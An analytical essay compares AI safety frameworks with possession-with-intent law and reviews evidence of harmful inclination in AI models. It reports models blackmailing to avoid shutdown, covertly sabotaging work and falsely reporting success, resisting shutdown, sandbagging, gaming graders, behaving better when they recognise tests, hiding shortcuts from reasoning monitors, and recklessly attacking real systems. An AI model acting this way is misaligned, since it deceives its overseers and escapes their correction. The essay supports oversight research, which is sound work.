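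Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, brings in inclination at a similar point. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic asks whether such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely if somebody or something directed it toward that goal. It does not ask at this stage whether the system has the goal. Because the threshold depends on access as well as skill, the same model could be below it as a homework helper and above it as an engineer inside an AI company.

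Above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As the models improve, the developer will probably need some combination of the following:

- restrictions and code review that leave a model few opportunities for sabotage;
- tests showing that the models could not carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices;
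- monitoring or limits on how staff use the models;
- evidence that the models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

A developer with poor evidence about an AI's inclinations could rely more on monitoring. Anthropic sets a higher standard for systems that can automate AI research. Such systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the safety argument, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

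These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow them regardless of what its competitors do, but it does promise to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence of a significant lead. Earlier versions were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organization, explains that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Until the rewrite of February 2026, crossing a threshold for AI research ability also obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed that threshold, but said that possibility was becoming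 difficult to rule out.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed the current threshold for AI research, which a doubling in the pace of AI progress can satisfy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a filing for the company's stock market listing based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold can apply to a company's progress as a whole. A possession offense has no equivalent, because it requires that the person already have the item.

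### Weighing the factors

Anthropic combines evidence about capability and inclination in reports on its own models. For each way Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) assesses how much reassurance comes from the model's capabilities, from its goals and propensities, and from the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behavior. It also considers factors specific to that pathway.

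Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* treats the claim about covert capabilities as the most important. It represents the risk from each type of misalignment as the product of three terms. For known misalignment, it rates the first term high because Anthropic has seen examples, and the other two low because Anthropic expects little harm and expects its safeguards to limit that harm.

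Multiplying probabilities lets a high value for one element offset a low value for another, whereas criminal courts do not let strong proof of possession make up for weak proof of purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 10 chance of having a dangerous tendency. If it has the tendency, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it could act on it unnoticed, and a 1 in 5 chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 1 in 1,000. A model with twice the chance of a dangerous tendency and half the chance of acting unnoticed has the same overall risk.

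As with the clues in drug cases, estimates of capability and inclination also shouldn't be treated as independent. A model with a harmful aim might be more likely to conceal its abilities during testing, so a low estimate of covert capability would be least reliable for the models where accuracy matters most, those with harmful aims.

### Evidence of alignment during training

OpenAI now considers inclination at an earlier stage. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Around the same time, early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

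OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by requiring "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behave. It also began monitoring more of its training, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

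Under this approach, the evasive model could be held back before its training finished, which Google's rule does not require. But OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still developing a framework for them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing as a step in deploying models inside the company. Capability still determines the tier, but evidence of inclination increasingly affects whether work on a model continues.

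### The European and Chinese frameworks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" as sources of risk. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for example through the tools and systems it can reach.

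The propensities in the Code include a tendency to deceive, harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "lawlessness". A model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. This is an objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin recommend, so nobody has to decide what the model intended.

Developers who sign the Code must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers leave propensities out. Signatories must still consider propensities when they analyze the risk, so evidence that a model is evasive should count against the model even if it does not change the tier.

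A 2025 Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI connects the elements more closely. It analyzes a danger by considering together the environment where people deploy a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. In misuse, the source is a person, such as a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. In loss of control, the source is the model, so its inclination matters. The environment is similar to the location requirement in the English ban on carrying knives, which applies in public places but not at home.

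The two organizations use this analysis to set "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing a red line calls for suspending development or deployment. Of the frameworks here, this one most closely resembles a possession-with-intent offense in structure, because the scenario requires both a threat source and the capability. But the threat source can be a malicious user, so a well-behaved model may still cross a red line.

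### Rules that respond to behavior

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Most kinds of incident involve death, injury or other actual harm, but one kind does not require any. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

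The candid model would never trigger such a report, and the evasive model would do so only if its deception showed that the risk of catastrophe had increased. A weak model that clumsily fakes a test result has deceived its developer, but it may pose no greater risk than before. Capability therefore matters to the rule because it affects the level of risk. Since the rule applies only after a model has deceived its developer, it resembles the law of attempt more than a possession offense, although it requires only a report.

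SB 53 does not require developers to report deception under this heading if it occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it, though similar deception during ordinary work could count. Requiring these reports would give developers a reason to avoid difficult tests, but the exclusion leaves out much of the evidence about inclination that they collect on purpose.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI uses nearly the same words to define loss of control. These crimes depend on a state of mind, so a person who takes someone else's money by honest mistake is not a thief. If a model transfers money to the wrong account, a developer has to decide whether to compare it to a human who made the same mistake or one who meant to steal.

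In September 2026 OpenAI began voluntarily reporting some misbehavior by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Because a report can concern behavior that is merely unexpected, the scheme can cover incidents well below SB 53's threshold of catastrophic risk.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has used inclination as a limit on its own. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The limit applied to strong and weak models alike. A model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass, though the test puts pressure on models to lie and so does not show how often they lie in ordinary use. A company can revise such a figure whenever it likes,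 and anyone relying on this one should compare it with xAI's latest framework.

A rule that mentions inclination may still lead to very little measurement of it. In 2026 Meta published a preparedness report on its Code World Model, a model that writes and reasons about code. The report included tests of dangerous capabilities but only one test of propensity. A model can answer questions honestly and still take forbidden shortcuts when writing software, so a single test leaves most of its tendencies unexamined. Meta also released the model's weights publicly, so others can change its tendencies by training it further.

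### Red lines around behavior

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a set of red lines for AI, some of which would ban behavior and others capability. One is that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", which a model crosses only by acting. Another is that no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A model that could copy itself without approval but never tried to would cross that line, so the rule resembles the ban on machine guns.

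The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. That ban would depend on a system's abilities, not its inclinations.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behavior, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Where that harm condition is met, the ban covers a company that designs a system to distort people's choices, and may also cover one whose system does so by accident. Prosecutors of a possession-with-intent offense, by contrast, must prove intent.

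A government can punish a developer after its model breaks a ban on certain behavior. To enforce the ban before the model breaks it, the government would need to predict what the model will do from evidence of its capability, inclination or both.

| Rule | Capability test | Inclination test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, misuse levels | Enough extra help to attackers to add to severe harm | None | Safeguards before outside release |
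| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Could get around basic oversight | "Very unlikely" to have the necessary propensities | Excuses extra deployment safeguards, but not security |
| Google, AI research levels | Has sped up AI progress, or could automate research teams | Information on propensities | Helps to set the strength of safeguards |
| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers | Autonomy and ability to deceive | None | Safeguards to match the tier |
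| OpenAI, training since August 2026 | Applies most strictly to the most capable models | Evidence of aligned behavior | Affects whether training continues |
| Anthropic, high-stakes misalignment | Capacity for subterfuge, with access and heavy reliance | Evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage | One support for the safety argument |
| EU Code of Practice | Required in risk tiers | Part of risk analysis; optional in tiers | Informs the decision to go ahead |
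| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Capability that makes the harm possible | Model's tendencies, when it is the threat source | Stronger safeguards or suspension |
| SB 53, deception incidents | Indirect, through increased catastrophic risk | Actual deception of the developer | Report to the state |
| xAI, August 2025 | None | Dishonest in fewer than half of test cases | Condition of deployment |
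| Beijing red lines | Being able to copy or improve itself without approval | Acting to gain undue power | Ban |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None | Harmful manipulation, by objective or effect | Ban |

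## Evidence of harmful inclination in AI models

A rule based partly on a model's inclination requires evidence of that inclination. Google, for example, can skip some safeguards if a model is "very unlikely" to have dangerous propensities. Nobody can observe an inclination directly, just as police can't see what a man intends to do with a bag of cocaine. Researchers infer it from what a model does in staged scenarios, what it writes while it works, and what they find when they investigate a suspicious act. This evidence is circumstantial, so its strength depends on how often a harmless model would behave the same way.

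Harmful behavior by an AI model can have innocent explanations that differ from those defense lawyers offer in drug cases. The model may have misread its instructions, obeyed a person who seemed to have authority, or recognized that the scene was fictional and played along. Good behavior can also mislead, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in actual use.

### Choices under pressure

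The simplest kind of test gives a model a harmful way to finish a job and records whether the model takes it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 such scenarios, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources. Each scenario gives the model a role, a task and two tools that could complete the task. One tool is safe. The other simulates a dangerous ability, and the instructions forbid its use and describe the harm it would cause. Using the forbidden tool takes no skill, so the model's choice reflects inclination rather than capability.

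The safe tool always returns an error message, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. It receives up to 12 messages that press it increasingly hard to finish. Depending on the run, they concern a deadline, money, scarce computing resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, or assurances that hardly anyone is checking. The deadline messages start with more than six months to go and end with less than an hour. The first messages are automated notices, and later ones come from executives and board members.

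The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool, for six of the 12 models. For the last column, the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
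| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under full pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who tested them only without pressure would have missed this difference, just as a court that ignored conditional intent would miss the intent of a carjacker who would shoot only drivers who resist.

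In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The instructions still identified the tool and warned against it, so a model that avoided it only under the old name was reacting to the word "force" more than to the consequences. General ability made little difference to a model's score, which had a correlation of only about 0.10 with its rating on a popular leaderboard. This supports measuring inclination separately from capability.

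When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules does not explain these results. But a model might reasonably be unsure whether a board member who demands results within the hour has overridden the rule. The comparison with the calm version is also not quite fair, because a model at full pressure had up to 156 turns in which to give up on the broken tool, against 12 with no pressure. The extra turns cannot fully explain the difference, since some models made over 90% of their forbidden calls directly after a new message arrived. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how pressure works than of how any system in use now behaves.

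Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of 2025 left more to the model's initiative. Models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. An obvious objection is that the contrived scenario gave the models a motive and the means for blackmail, and few other options.

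Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. A better score on a well-known test still needs scrutiny. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training a model directly on cases like the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it on a different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehavior on one such test to about zero.

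Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company whose team plans to remove some of another model's internal representations, including those that model uses to describe its own states. The agent has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped the data for the removal with a file of zeros. The training ran normally but removed nothing, and the agent reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the swap only when the lead asked pointed questions about the run.

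In 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times and hid it 11 times. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked the work openly. Claude Opus 4.6 openly blocked the work in 13 of its 20 runs.

The concealment is stronger evidence of harmful inclination than the interference. A confused agent might block an experiment by mistake, and a principled one might block it and explain why, but neither has a reason to falsely report success. However, the researchers refined the scenario by testing it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different scenario might have led a different model to do the same, and Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank the models.

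### When a model recognizes a test

In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scene might be an evaluation, more often than any other model. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. The model covertly sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs where it voiced a suspicion and four of the eight where it didn't. The awareness therefore made little visible difference, though there were too few runs to draw a firm conclusion.

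The effect was much larger in the 2025 blackmail experiments. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, but its own written conclusions determined which group each run fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the model might be more likely to treat the situation as real once it has settled on blackmail.

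A cleaner method is to change one thing and compare the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

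Peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it tentative, and later became less sure of the original interpretation. The added sentence may also have hinted at what the user wanted, just as a student who hears that the examiner will check the working shows more of it without being a cheat the rest of the time. Still, a regulator can learn little from the 7% figure about tasks without such a label. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of temptations, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and in some runs it misreported the numbers in its own code. Peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and is mainly better at spotting a trap.

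Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an overview by Google DeepMind's safety team, report that Gemini models sometimes did so because they took the scenario as a test of strategic skill rather than good conduct. A model that schemes in what it takes for a strategy game would not necessarily scheme at work. Bad test results can therefore overstate a harmful inclination, while good ones can understate it, so testers cannot adjust every score in the same direction.

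Testers also cannot count on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers at OpenAI saw a growing amount of metagaming, their term for reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen, outside the story of the task. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is harmless in itself, and a careful worker might do it too, but a model would have to do it before it could get around its monitors. The researchers warn that it may not stay visible in what models write. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agreed list of research priorities, describes abilities and behaviors that undermine control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice, and names evaluation awareness among the tendencies that researchers need to overcome.

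### Traps made from real work

A honeypot test gives a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. The chance usually looks too good to be real, which can reveal the test. Google DeepMind's team builds its honeypots from real situations in which people have deployed its models, so there are fewer signs that the model is being tested.

The team also chose temptations that a well-behaved model would be very unlikely to accept, which addresses innocent explanations before the test. Nearly any model might misuse a tool while struggling with a broken one, but few would sabotage a project by accident. The tester is looking for the equivalent of evidence that drug suppliers often leave and users almost never do.

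Passing a honeypot test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Shah and Farquhar hope to catch early, clumsy schemers, meaning models that work toward hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They doubt that the honeypots would catch a very competent one, and a schemer good enough to avoid the trap leaves the same record as an honest model.

Automated audits give up some of that realism to run more tests. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, an AI auditor simulates a situation over many turns with the model under test. Lynch and colleagues used Petri for their sabotage scene and had another model, GPT-5.5, sort the runs into categories. Google DeepMind's Gram builds on Petri, focuses on sabotage and makes the scenes more realistic. It also tries to identify the cause of any misbehavior automatically, which helps because an audit can produce far more suspicious transcripts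 than people can read.

Audits can mislead because one AI system writes the scenario and may also judge the result. If the auditor makes a user's request vague, the model being tested may misunderstand it, and the judge may then record the misunderstanding as sabotage. For their case studies, Lynch and colleagues read the transcripts themselves before describing any as evidence of misalignment.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's newest flagship model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this behavior, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

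### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of the situations that give it the chance. The probability that it behaves well *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of tests has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a lapse, and a model that misbehaves more often has a smaller chance. A tester who sees no misbehavior in 1,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3/*n* for any large number *n* of clean tests.

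The 0.3% limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero. But a rate that high would matter when millions of people use a model, because it would mean 3,000 harmful acts in every million chances to misbehave.

Evaluation awareness raises the ceiling. If the model recognized 800 of the 1,000 tests, a cautious tester counts only the other 200, because a model that always behaves when it recognizes a test would have passed those 800 however it behaves at other times. The ceiling is then 3/200, or 1.5%, which would allow up to 15,000 harmful acts in a million chances.

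| Clean tests that count | Ceiling on the rate | Harmful acts permitted in a million chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Throwing out all 800 runs is the pessimistic choice. They are good evidence if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, but the tester would have to show that first. The true number may also be higher than 800, because testers usually learn that a model recognized a test only if it wrote so. If it recognized all 1,000, the clean record puts no upper limit on how often the model would misbehave when it doesn't recognize a test.

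The formula also requires independent tests, so running one scene 1,000 times gives weaker evidence than running 1,000 different scenes. The tests must also resemble the situations the model will encounter. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes would have passed any number of tests that never mentioned fish. An upper limit on the rate of harmful acts also doesn't measure how bad each act would be.

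Many published tests use far fewer than 1,000 runs. In the sabotage scene, ten models never hid an intervention, but each had only 20 runs, so the results for any one of them are consistent with a true rate of hiding interventions as high as about 14%.

### Written reasoning as an admission

The closest AI equivalent to the messages on a dealer's phone is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write as they work through a task. In the run where Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the file of zeros, it had written that canceling the job would alert the team, and continued, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." Writing that would make it hard for a person to claim a misunderstanding.

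Developers already use models' written reasoning to catch them taking shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model might, for instance, rewrite a test so that faulty code passes. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model read another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking. This could catch far more than monitoring actions and results alone, and a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one, o3-mini.

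A model's written reasoning does not always faithfully show how it reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that unfaithful reasoning tends to occur on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. On a hard task, they argue, the model needs to write to get the answer, much as most people need paper for long division, so it would be difficult to leave a complicated plot out of the written reasoning. The argument is weaker for a small lie that takes no planning than for elaborate sabotage.

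Using a model's written reasoning as evidence of its inclinations also assumes that training has not taught the model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

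If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the silent ones would have gone from about 11 to 46 and the openly discussed ones from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have reported a modest improvement, even though the total rose and the hidden ones roughly quadrupled.

Google has fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The run was small and wasn't used to produce any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* had earlier reported that a light penalty could make models behave better,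 but that heavy training against a monitor taught them to hide what they were doing.

Some models may be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning even if no training accident taught them to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusual control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. Incriminating reasoning from such a model is still evidence of harmful inclination, because the model has little reason to make up a harmful plan unless it thinks it is playing a role. But reasoning that shows no harmful intent is weaker evidence that the model is harmless than it would be from a model without that control.

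### Why lie detectors are hard to check

If models can avoid revealing deception in what they write, researchers would like a detector that finds it in the model's internal activity instead. Such a detector is hard to test because researchers need to know for certain when the model is being deceptive. When testing a lie detector on people, they can ask half of the participants to lie about which card they are holding and check whether the detector identifies the liars.

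Researchers do not know for certain when a model is lying. A false answer is a lie only if the model had the right answer and meant to mislead somebody, and a deception detector is supposed to find out whether both are true. A model instructed to lie may just be following instructions or acting a role, and a model that says something false unprompted may be mistaken. A detector could score 99% on instructed lies by recognizing role-play and still miss a real deception. Google DeepMind's *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers do not yet have the confidently labeled examples they would need. More broadly, Shah and Farquhar think that tests able to withstand a deceptive model would be hugely important and seem very hard to achieve.

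Researchers who label a model's answers as lies because they look like lies would train the detector to repeat their mistakes. The police expert's claim that he had never met a mere user with 17 packets of heroin is similarly circular, since he may have counted anyone carrying that many as a dealer.

### Model forensics

Model forensics is the investigation of whether a model's suspicious act came from a harmful aim or an innocent cause. The answer affects how developers should respond. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of blocking an unwanted action with a simple text filter. The filter may be enough if the model acted out of confusion, but a model that was deliberately working around its developers will work around the filter too, so they need stronger and more expensive measures.

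In the best-known case, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown. They had been told both to finish the work and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When investigators at Google DeepMind made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The resistance had resembled self-preservation, a motive that theorists of AI risk have long predicted, but a model that wanted to stay running would have had as much reason to resist after the clarification as before.

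That result clears the models of the motive but not entirely of the behavior. An agent that disables its off switch is dangerous even if it does so only to finish a spreadsheet. But the finding does change when to expect the danger, which is when instructions are ambiguous rather than when somebody threatens to turn the model off. It also suggests an easy remedy, writing clearer instructions.

Ambiguity does not explain every case as clearly. OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on some tests, a practice known as sandbagging, but two teams disagree about why. One forensic investigation attributed it entirely to unclear instructions. Schoen and colleagues (2025) had varied more features of the tests, including the consequences of a high score, and found that neither following instructions nor trying to please an imagined grader fully accounted for it.

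Researchers are trying to make these investigations more systematic. *Model Incrimination* (2026) offers six practice settings in which models do worrying things, and a procedure for listing possible causes and then testing them. The basic technique is to change one detail at a time. If a model cheats only when it misunderstands a file name, clarifying the name should end the cheating.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, varies 12 factors together in its experiments and uses statistical methods to estimate how much each one changes the rate of unauthorized behavior. Six are strategic, such as a conflict between the model and its operators, a threat to its continued operation, or monitoring of its actions. These should matter if the model is pursuing a goal of its own. The other six are non-strategic and have no bearing on any such goal. A rise in misconduct when monitoring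 stops is therefore stronger evidence of harmful inclination than a rise caused by a non-strategic factor.

The most detailed forensic study so far covers four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and said there was no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

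Investigators edited the evidence in Claude Mythos 5's record and restarted the model from points partway through. When the edits made it clearer that the systems it was attacking were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown individual results without the history, were much more likely to think those results came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue.

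The experiment largely rules out an honest mistake, but the investigators also found no sign of a hidden aim. The models stayed with the assigned exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to cover their tracks. Anthropic calls the remaining fault recklessness, and it fits the Model Penal Code's definition of that term fairly well. A possession-with-intent offense would not cover recklessness, but a safety rule probably should, because the owners of the systems suffered the same harm as if the models had intended it.

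The other models' behavior was easier to excuse. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that it had made a careless mistake about permission. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so a single run, good or bad, may not show how a model usually behaves.

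Written reasoning also served poorly as evidence in the Mythos 5 case. When Anthropic ran its new monitors over the old records, the monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the incident, because the model had insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this too. A different monitor, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behavior reliably.

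Anthropic then rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to say how they would behave on the real internet. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its permitted scope, so its earlier clean results did not cover that situation.

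## How a two-element rule for AI could be built and where it fails

Suppose a government wants to restrict a model only if it can break into well-protected computer networks and is also inclined to do so without permission. The rule's drafters must define each element, specify the link between them, decide who must prove them, and set a consequence. They must also decide beforehand what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, because evidence about a model's inclinations will often be thin or mixed.

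The capability element should name a particular harm and the ability that makes it possible, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected networks without human guidance, because testers cannot check whether a model is simply "dangerous". The inclination element should specify a type of conduct, a range of situations and a rate, such as attacking systems without their owners' permission in more than one of every 10,000 opportunities. The situations should include ones where the model is under pressure or given a trigger phrase, since an inclination that appears only under certain conditions still counts.

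The capability and the inclination have to concern the same harm. In *Turner*, proof that a man dealt in heroin did not show what he meant to do with his cocaine. Likewise, if a model is very good at hacking and tends to flatter its users, the flattery does not make a cyberattack more likely. The two elements also have to exist at the same time, as they do in a possession offense, so tests of a model in March are weak evidence about a version trained for six more months.

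### Proving that one element is absent

A model crosses this line only if it has both elements, so a developer can show that it has not crossed the line by proving that it lacks either one. If C stands for the capability and I for the inclination, then

not (C and I) = (not C) or (not I)

Google DeepMind has used this logic for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the argument that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm covertly, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on at least one. Both are abilities, but the logic works the same way when one element is an inclination.

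In practice, it is much easier to prove that a model lacks a capability than that it lacks a harmful inclination. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument that a system could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to", which makes its inclinations irrelevant. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that if a skilled person cannot do serious damage with a model's hacking ability, the model probably cannot do it alone.

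Proving that a model lacks an inclination is a different kind of task. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, with safety research, which must show what nobody can make it do. A single break-in proves that a model can break in, but a model that has gone a long time without doing so might still do it later. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) concluded that developers could not yet rest a safety case mainly on evidence of good alignment, because researchers did not agree on how to make that argument or whether it could be made. Google's rule for its stealth level now lets the company rely on such evidence to skip some safeguards.

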